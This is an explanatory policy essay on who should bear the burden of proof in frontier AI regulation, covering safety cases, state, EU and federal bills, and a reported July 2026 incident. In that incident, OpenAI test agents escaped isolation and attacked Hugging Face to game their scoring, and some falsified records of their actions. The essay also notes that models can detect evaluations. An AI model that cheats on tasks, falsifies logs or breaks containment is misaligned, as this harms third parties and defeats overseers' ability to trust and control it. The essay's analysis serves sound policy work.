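The main objection to making developers prove their models are safe is that they may be unable to do so. Buhl and colleagues concede that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety" of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example safety arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful AI. None got full marks on all three. If a law required proof that nobody could supply, it would effectively ban even safe models indefinitely.

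From a safety engineering perspective, Feakins and colleagues argue that existing proposals rely too heavily on tests at the end of development. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only a small part of the evidence. A safety case that mainly reports a failure to find faults can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer already planned. Kehoe's surveys had a similar weakness, since they looked for visible lead poisoning and found none.

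Lead has the same effect on the body whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may behave differently during a test. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

One reply from supporters of safety cases is that a developer has to show only that a model's risk is below a threshold, not that it is zero. This answers J. F. Cole's objection that the required proof is undefined. It also lightens the burden on weaker models, which can pass with an inability argument, meaning evidence that they are not capable of causing the harm in question.

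But researchers are far from agreeing on a threshold. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe over a limited period as an example of an acceptable risk, while the imaginary chatbot's risk has to stay below 1 in 10 million a year. The two figures cover different harms and periods, but one is 10,000 times the other. A threshold is also of little use if nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough to tell whether a system meets it.

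Developers already use thresholds based on what a model can do, which are easier to measure. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company in effect placed the burden of proof on itself when deciding on safeguards, but it still released the model despite the uncertainty.

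Another reply is to limit how people use the model. A developer that cannot show a model is safe for everyone may be able to show that it is safe for vetted customers, or when it has no internet access. The public then keeps some of the benefit, but this approach depends on the limits working. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated.

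Developers can also release a model in stages, as drug companies do in trials. Clymer and colleagues propose approving a system for a limited period, having auditors monitor it, and withdrawing approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing regulation itself in stages. At first, developers would only notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need approval before training, as companies do before launching a rocket.

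Staged release is good at revealing common harms but poor at revealing rare ones. If n users try a model and none of them causes serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

at 95 percent confidence. A trial with 10,000 users and no serious incident is therefore consistent with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 incidents among 100 million users. A catastrophe might need only one.

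Together, these replies make the burden workable for weaker models and many restricted uses, but not yet for a model that could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards failed. Clymer and colleagues think that showing such a model to be trustworthy will probably require fundamental research advances. People who consider catastrophe a serious possibility will see this as a good reason to withhold the model, while those who consider it remote will conclude that the burden is unreasonable.

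### Evidence before binding rules

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that if governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". By this reasoning, weaker evidence could justify measures that commit society to less. The court in *Reserve Mining* reasoned similarly when it chose a slower remedy because the evidence of danger was weak.

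Bommasani and four of those co-authors also worked on the California report the following year. That report calls for evidence-based policy too, but counts more things as evidence, including simulations, comparisons with past cases and attempts to make an AI model misbehave. It argues that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would cause extensive harm. By this standard, the models that predicted ozone loss in 1974 would have been a legitimate basis for policy before anyone had measured a loss.

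The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, calls such estimates meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that people can keep control of it without drastic policy interventions.

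Nobody has data on how often advanced AI causes catastrophes. Without a reliable probability, nobody can calculate the expected harm of selling a model or the expected loss from withholding it, so the lack of data does not favour either default. Scientists had no past cases to draw on for CFCs in 1974 either, but they had a chemical mechanism that laboratories could test step by step. No comparably well-tested account exists of how AI would cause a catastrophe, and that is a better reason for caution about predictions of one than the lack of past cases.

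Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known demand for evidence of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow. In December 2024 he argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He wrote that the discussion had so far rested on research questions and hypotheticals.

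Suppose a novice with a search engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain weapon, and a chatbot raises this to 1.2 in 1,000. The chatbot's marginal risk, the risk it adds, is 0.2 in 1,000, so banning it would leave five-sixths of the risk in place. Marginal risk is the right measure of what a restriction would achieve, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on it.

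Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. If each new model is 10 percent riskier than its predecessor and regulators compare it only with that predecessor, no single release will look alarming, but after ten releases the risk will be 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Kehoe made a similar mistake when he compared Americans with Mexican villagers who already had lead in their blood. Regulators can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first chatbots. Casado's rule also does not specify who must measure the marginal risk, and a government would need the developers' data to do it.

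The absence of past disasters is weak evidence when disasters are rare. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If every mission carried the same risk, nine successes would rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent.

Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They object that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had company ties it did not list. According to a later note, some authors had unlisted affiliations. Such ties justify disclosure and closer checking, but they do not make the argument wrong. People with sound reasons for waiting may use the same words as people who only want to delay.

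Private findings that contradict a company's public statements would be better evidence of bad faith. Bommasani and colleagues write that ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative, but they say they do not mean to attribute the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers.

### Rules that produce evidence

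Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

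They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by independent outsiders, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. Krueger, who also co-wrote the proposal for affirmative safety, evidently sees no conflict between the two approaches. Process rules place the burden of production on developers but leave the burden of persuasion with the government, so a model still remains on the market by default unless the government acts on what it learns.

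Requiring documentation also changes what companies find out. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice not to record dangers in internal documents, because an opposing lawyer may later show them to a jury. If every developer had to write a risk assessment, and courts could compare it with competitors' assessments, a company could no longer protect itself by leaving dangers unrecorded. The asbestos companies of the 1930s had no duty to write such assessments.

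Critics worry that the paperwork would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. That reply is weaker for small companies, which may not have made such promises. Casper and colleagues also argue that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. This is convincing as long as the information is accurate, but a duty to report does not guarantee accuracy, as the poor chemical files submitted under REACH showed.

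Bommasani and colleagues address this weakness with a policy of "trust but verify". They propose having developers publish their safety practices and test results, protecting outside researchers who check the claims, and setting up a system for reporting harm after release. Independent checks matter because companies can distort even public evidence, as tobacco companies did for decades.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

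Most appeals to the absence of observed harm date from 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many sceptics had regarded such behaviour as speculative. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

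Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR found that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, although they recognised that this was outside their tasks. They also researched how to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the records METR examined contained falsified entries, all small in scale.

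Outsiders were able to investigate because OpenAI chose to let them in. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR reported that, except where it said so, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, using one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they warned that they had probably not caught all its errors.

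The break-in shows that AI agents can cooperate to attack an outside company without human instructions, and that a leading developer failed to contain them. Loss of control is therefore no longer purely hypothetical.

However, the break-in does not show that such systems will cause a catastrophe. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to gain lasting power. A month earlier, METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) had found that agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks, but it reported no known egregious acts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. For the test, OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards that METR thought would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems, so the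 company still controlled the computers they ran on.

Experts disagree about how alarming this is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months before. Cotra expects agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and fears that later groups of agents will be better at hiding their activity.

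In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) blames the company instead, writing that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also blames neglect of basic engineering. Klonick still grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim some vindication, since they had warned of this scenario for years.

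The less likely the break-in would have been if AI were not catastrophically dangerous, the more it should raise anyone's estimate of catastrophe. Someone who put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 5 percent should raise it to about 14 percent if the break-in was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. If careless engineering made the break-in almost equally likely in both worlds, say with a ratio of 1.2, the estimate should rise only to about 6 percent. The Antarctic ozone hole was similarly ambiguous evidence against CFCs in 1985.

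Both explanations support making developers produce more evidence. Klonick, who opposes building policy around runaway machines, wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and liability for harm to third parties. The break-in happened during internal testing, so a rule that required proof of safety only before release would not have prevented it. The FDA's drug rules, by contrast, cover trials as well as sales.

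Exercises in April and June 2025 had already provided some evidence of the problem. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, they simulated a loss of control at an AI developer and showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities. A policymaker who accepted only observed harm as evidence would have had to ignore these results.

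### AI compared with the three substances

The history of lead, CFCs and asbestos is relevant to AI only to the extent that those cases resemble it. The last column of the table shows which side each difference favours.

| Feature | Lead, CFCs and asbestos | Frontier AI | The difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger known beforehand | Known for lead, suspected early for asbestos, unknown for CFCs | Fraud and similar harms are established; catastrophe is disputed | Evidence first |
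| Data held by the maker | Mostly, for lead and asbestos; less so for CFCs | Mostly, though outsiders can test released models | A duty on developers to disclose |
| Delay before harm appears | Often decades | Often days or months; unknown for catastrophe | Evidence first, except for catastrophe |
| Reversibility | Slow or impossible | Easy for a model on the developer's computers, impossible once others have copies | Evidence first for hosted models; a burden on developers before they publish a model |
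| Substitutes | Imperfect or slow to arrive | The previous model, for many uses | A burden on developers, if delays are short |
| Number of producers | One early seller of TEL, about 20 CFC makers, many asbestos companies | A handful | A burden on developers |
| Size of benefits | Large, but in particular uses | Potentially large across the whole economy | Evidence first |
| International rivalry | Weak for lead, strong for CFCs | Strong | A joint rule over a national one |

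The difference in prior knowledge supports the sceptics' case. The dispute over TEL was only about the dose, whereas AI experts disagree about whether the worst harm is possible at all. Even the early case against CFCs was stronger in this respect, because the models of ozone loss gave roughly similar results. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think societal-scale harm from AI is decades away, while others think it could come within months.

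Waiting for evidence of ordinary harms is also easier to justify when those harms appear quickly, because a government can correct its mistake sooner. Asbestos disease took decades to appear, whereas Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack within a week of its start. Lead did its harm gradually, which gave regulators many chances to stop it, but an AI catastrophe might come without smaller accidents first, or the accidents might go unnoticed.

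Whether a mistake can be undone depends on how a company releases its model. OpenAI can withdraw a model from every customer at once if it runs only on OpenAI's computers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already on thousands of other computers. This is a good reason to require more proof before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as an online service.

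Delay does less harm when a substitute exists. If a government holds back a new model for three months, people can keep using the old one, so they lose only the new model's added benefit during that time. Anyone who counts only the risk that a new model adds should also count only the benefit it adds. That benefit may still be large, for instance if the new model speeds up medical research, and a long series of delays would do far more harm than a single one.

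AI models also change much faster than chemicals. TEL was the same compound in 1965 as in 1925, so 40 years of research on it remained relevant. Developers may replace a model within months, before outsiders have finished studying it. Under the Kehoe rule, regulators would then always be gathering evidence about a model that had already been replaced. Only the developer can study a model before its release, which is a reason to give the developer the burden of production.

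Having few producers makes oversight cheaper, but they are not all in one country. Bommasani and colleagues list models from eight companies as examples of the frontier in March 2025, and three of those companies were Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. A burden of proof that bound only American developers could cost them sales without making the world much safer. DuPont made the same objection to a purely American limit on CFCs.

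## Who bears the burden in frontier AI laws and bills

American states that regulate frontier AI require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to prove that a model is safe. Most federal proposals from 2026 would add outside checks and let the government stop a dangerous model. They differ on who would have to justify stopping it and whether the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

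### SB 1047 and the veto

California came close to adopting a stricter rule in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such harm was "unreasonable", a term that had already caused problems in TSCA.

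SB 1047 would have required developers to do the assessment and keep the records, but not to get permission before releasing a model. If the state disagreed with a developer's judgment, the attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a court. The bill therefore put the burden of production on developers and left the burden of persuasion with the state. An inconclusive assessment would not have blocked a release, though a developer that went ahead would have taken a legal risk.

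Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted but had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Kehoe had also asked for facts, but Newsom did not make observed harm a condition for acting, and wrote that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe. He also asked experts for the California report on frontier AI policy, and on 29 September 2025 he signed a law based largely on the report's approach.

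### Laws that require disclosure

That law, SB 53, applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new model before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

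The statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The developer decides how to measure that risk and how much of it is acceptable. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a company that misleads the public or breaks its own framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little, since a company can comply by following a weak framework but may break the law by falling short of an ambitious one.

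*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Early regulation may lock in rules that do not work, and late regulation may leave people exposed, so the law requires developers to produce evidence in the meantime. From 2027, California agencies must also report each year on incidents and recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Nobody had such a duty after the 1926 lead inquiry. But SB 53 does not specify what evidence would justify stopping a model, so legislators would have to pass another law to do that.

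New York's legislators, like California's, first passed a test of unreasonable risk and ended up with a duty to disclose. In June 2025 they passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the act close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with a similar framework, SB 315.

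The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". A developer can try to rebut the presumption with well-supported arguments, but if it fails, it must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer thus bears the burden of persuasion on whether these stricter duties apply. The duties do not include obtaining approval, and the European Commission has to act if it wants a model restricted or withdrawn.

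A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act is closer to affirmative safety. A developer that signs it must decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, and may release a model only after concluding that the risk is within that limit. But the developer sets the limit and judges its own model against it. The European system's future is also uncertain. In September 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the EU had just agreed to scale the system back.

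### The federal proposals

The table compares these laws with the main federal proposals.

| Rule | Who must show what | Test | If the question stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer assesses the risk; the state proves a violation | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer may release the model at its own legal risk |
| SB 53 | The developer publishes and reports; the state proves a violation | The developer's own framework | The model stays on the market |
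| EU AI Act | The developer tests and documents; the Commission justifies any restriction | Systemic risks assessed and reduced | The model stays on the market |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary justifies an emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | The order expires and the model returns |
| Senate draft | The developer shows its precautions on request | Reasonable steps | Not settled |
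| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department persuades a judge | Potential for more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | The model stays on the market |
| Federal testing bill of 2025 | The developer takes part in government tests | Compliance with the testing programme | No release until the developer complies |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed federal proposal. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It would require published frameworks, annual audits and incident reports, much as the states do. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

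The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, a model passes if

B > p × L,

where B is its expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Wasil and colleagues' example threshold for a biological catastrophe was 1 in 100,000, which this model would exceed a thousandfold. A benefit test responds to Sunstein's objection, because it counts what people lose when a product is withheld. But it also allows a very useful model to be very dangerous, and the people who bear the danger may not be those who receive the benefit.

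The bill handles marginal risk well. It excludes dangerous information only if that information is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not excuse its model by pointing to an equally dangerous one already on sale, so the baseline would not rise with each new model.

It also addresses some of the problems in the asbestos companies' contract with the Saranac Laboratory. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back an unwelcome result. The verifier could lose its licence if it approved precautions that proved inadequate. But people harmed by a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

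An unfavorable report from the verifier would not by itself stop a model. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the verifier's recommendations. The bill sets penalties for failing to respond, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The verifier would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours, only if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk.

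The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A first order could rest on a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. To keep a model off the market for a full year, the Secretary would have to make at least four written findings after the preliminary order (45 + 4 × 90 = 405 days). At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office also says that the Secretary "bears the burden".

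This burden is lighter than the one the EPA faced with asbestos. The Secretary would not have to show that a milder remedy would fail, as the EPA did under TSCA's "least burdensome" requirement, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Like the endangerment standard, the bill allows action on a risk before any harm occurs. But the risk has to be imminent, and the feared casualties or damage have to come from a single incident. Leaded gasoline would not have met that test, because it harmed millions of people slightly over many years.

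Supporters and critics largely agree on how the bill would work. The Foundation for American Innovation praises it for using the industry's expertise and having the Commerce Department intervene only against imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it did no harm, but concludes that the government could "still only act on large events". The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would clearly have been reportable, but to suspend the models involved, the Commerce Secretary would have needed to find that they could soon cause something far worse.

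Two details could weaken the bill over time. The duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the government licenses the first verifier that has room for a client. If officials are late in licensing one, nobody has to be assessed, much as Ethyl could sell MMT because the EPA was late with its testing rules. Officials may also raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than that, the bill won't cover them. This was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

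LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### The Senate's duty of care and Anthropic's judge

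Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would put more of the burden on developers. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would create a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

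A developer can prove that it took reasonable steps without proving that its model is safe. It could take every precaution known to the industry, and so meet its duty of care, but still have a dangerous model if those precautions are not good enough. The advantage of requiring proof of reasonable steps rather than proof of safety is that developers can meet the requirement today.

The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court and that the bill would override state AI laws. It also reported that negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. No text of the bill had appeared by then. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall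 out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November election.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court before it could block a model's release. Politico obtained the confidential text in October, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would examine the company and its models. If they found a catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

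Anthropic's draft uses almost the same harm threshold as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. TechSpot mocks this threshold for excluding $999 million in damage and 49 deaths. More importantly, Anthropic's draft uses the threshold to determine which models the government may stop, whereas SB 53 uses it to determine which risks a company has to write about.

Who has to go to court also affects whether a model stays in use while its risks are reviewed. Suppose the evidence about a model is ambiguous and a full review takes two months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model on the first day, and going to court would not automatically lift a final order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the judge ruled, unless the judge granted a temporary order. A dangerous model could cause a catastrophe in those two months.

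However, there is a good argument for involving a judge early, because a government could use safety as a pretext to punish a company it dislikes or help a competitor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who issued a provisional order would also decide the hearing on it, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until there was a final order. As a compromise, the law could let the Secretary act at once but require a judge's approval within a few days.

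### Other proposals and the voluntary accord

Some proposals would bar developers from releasing a model unless they first cooperate with the government. A 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would prohibit developers from releasing a covered model, even as open source, unless they were complying, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Another bill, which opponents blocked, would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Access or testing alone gives the government evidence and time but does not make a developer prove safety. The result then depends on whether anyone has the power to refuse the release.

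Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed AI safety principles in October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The principles do not specify how the standards would be enforced, so it is unclear whether failing a test would keep a model off the market. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence, under which developers who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison.

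Cantwell was not part of the Thune negotiations, but her principles matter more now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the November win could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The only national arrangement reached in 2026 is voluntary. President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, announced in September, is "morally binding" and, as TechSpot notes, relies largely on companies policing themselves. Nobody can enforce it, which was also the weakness of the Ethyl Corporation's promise in 1925. Public embarrassment can still make a company keep such a commitment, as DuPont found in 1988, but it helps if the promise is specific and can be checked against a measurement.

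### Why developers are asking for rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress for binding rules in 2026. In June, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Congress would write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law and then override the states. In September, OpenAI added a longer list of proposals, which according to Stanciuc included independent assessment, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, prompt notice when a model gets around security controls, and compulsory alignment tests before release.

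In September 2026, leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slowing the pace of development. The closest parallel is DuPont's letter of September 1986, in which the company accepted limits on CFC growth and asked for a treaty. The AI leaders have not gone as far as DuPont did in 1988, when it agreed to give up CFCs.

Sincere concern probably explains part of the change. OpenAI's list covers much of what went wrong in July, when its agents got out of a test environment. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It also reports that AI-related stocks fell worldwide after the executives called for a slowdown, so their appeal had a financial cost. Anthropic's warning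 to investors that AI could end humanity is weaker evidence, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Large companies could also gain from regulation. DuPont expected to sell substitutes at several times the price of CFCs. AI developers have no such substitute to sell, but a fixed cost hurts smaller competitors more. A testing programme that costs $50 million a year would take 0.5 percent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, and half at one with $100 million. This objection applies to some extent to OpenAI's proposal, which would base rules on a model's capabilities, but much less to the FRONTIER Act, whose most expensive duties apply only to the largest developers.

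Fear of state laws is easier to document. OpenAI first opposed SB 53, later lobbied to toughen it, and now wants Congress to adopt its substance and override state laws. The Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) lists preventing a patchwork of rules as one purpose of the FRONTIER Act. A single federal law would save developers from complying with many state laws, but unlike the treaty DuPont wanted, it would not bind foreign companies that sell nothing in the United States.

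Critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. In a letter to senators published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen writes that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The coalition wants the government to set binding standards and Congress to leave states free to go further. Stanciuc makes the milder point that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

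Timing can't distinguish these motives, because the July incident, new state laws and the Senate negotiations came within a few months of each other. The companies' proposals are more informative. OpenAI's proposed tests before release would put some of the burden on OpenAI, depending on who sets the passing mark. Anthropic's draft would accept outside evaluation but still require the government to persuade a judge. The strongest evidence of regulatory capture would be a federal law that overrode state laws and let developers write their own standards. The companies' support for regulation and the critics' suspicion of it don't show whether Congress is about to pass such a law.

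### OpenAI's safety cases and California's lawsuit

OpenAI has also moved part of the burden of proof onto itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it announced that it had introduced safety cases and would review each model before moving it from research to use by its staff, and again before release. Under this policy, an unanswered question about a model can delay the model's move to staff use or its release.

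But OpenAI employs the people who make the safety case, and a company can change its policy when a competitor gets ahead. The policy could be more reliable if a licensed verifier reviewed the safety cases, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. OpenAI could also include the policy in the framework it publishes under SB 53, and California could then penalise the company for not following it.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under existing law, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. As the plaintiff, the state will generally have to prove its case, which in a civil suit normally means showing that its claims are more likely true than not.

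Much may depend on what OpenAI should have foreseen. If a court applied the duty to test from *Borel*, the asbestos case, OpenAI could not plead ignorance of a danger it could have discovered. The state can cite the 2025 exercises that simulated a loss of control, and the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI can answer that the agents' behaviour surprised even specialists, including one who investigated it.

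The suit came four months after the incident, rather than decades later, as with asbestos, so a penalty or court order could still change how developers run their next tests. Congress may make such cases easier. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat released a draft in October that would help people harmed by AI sue developers for damages. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws, so it might still allow suits like California's while blocking new state rules on catastrophic risk.

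Liability could also discourage the openness that made the July incident well understood. OpenAI voluntarily let METR's investigators in, and the investigators' published findings may help the state's case. If other developers respond by keeping investigators out, courts will have less evidence in later cases. A legal duty to report incidents and admit investigators would prevent developers from making that choice.
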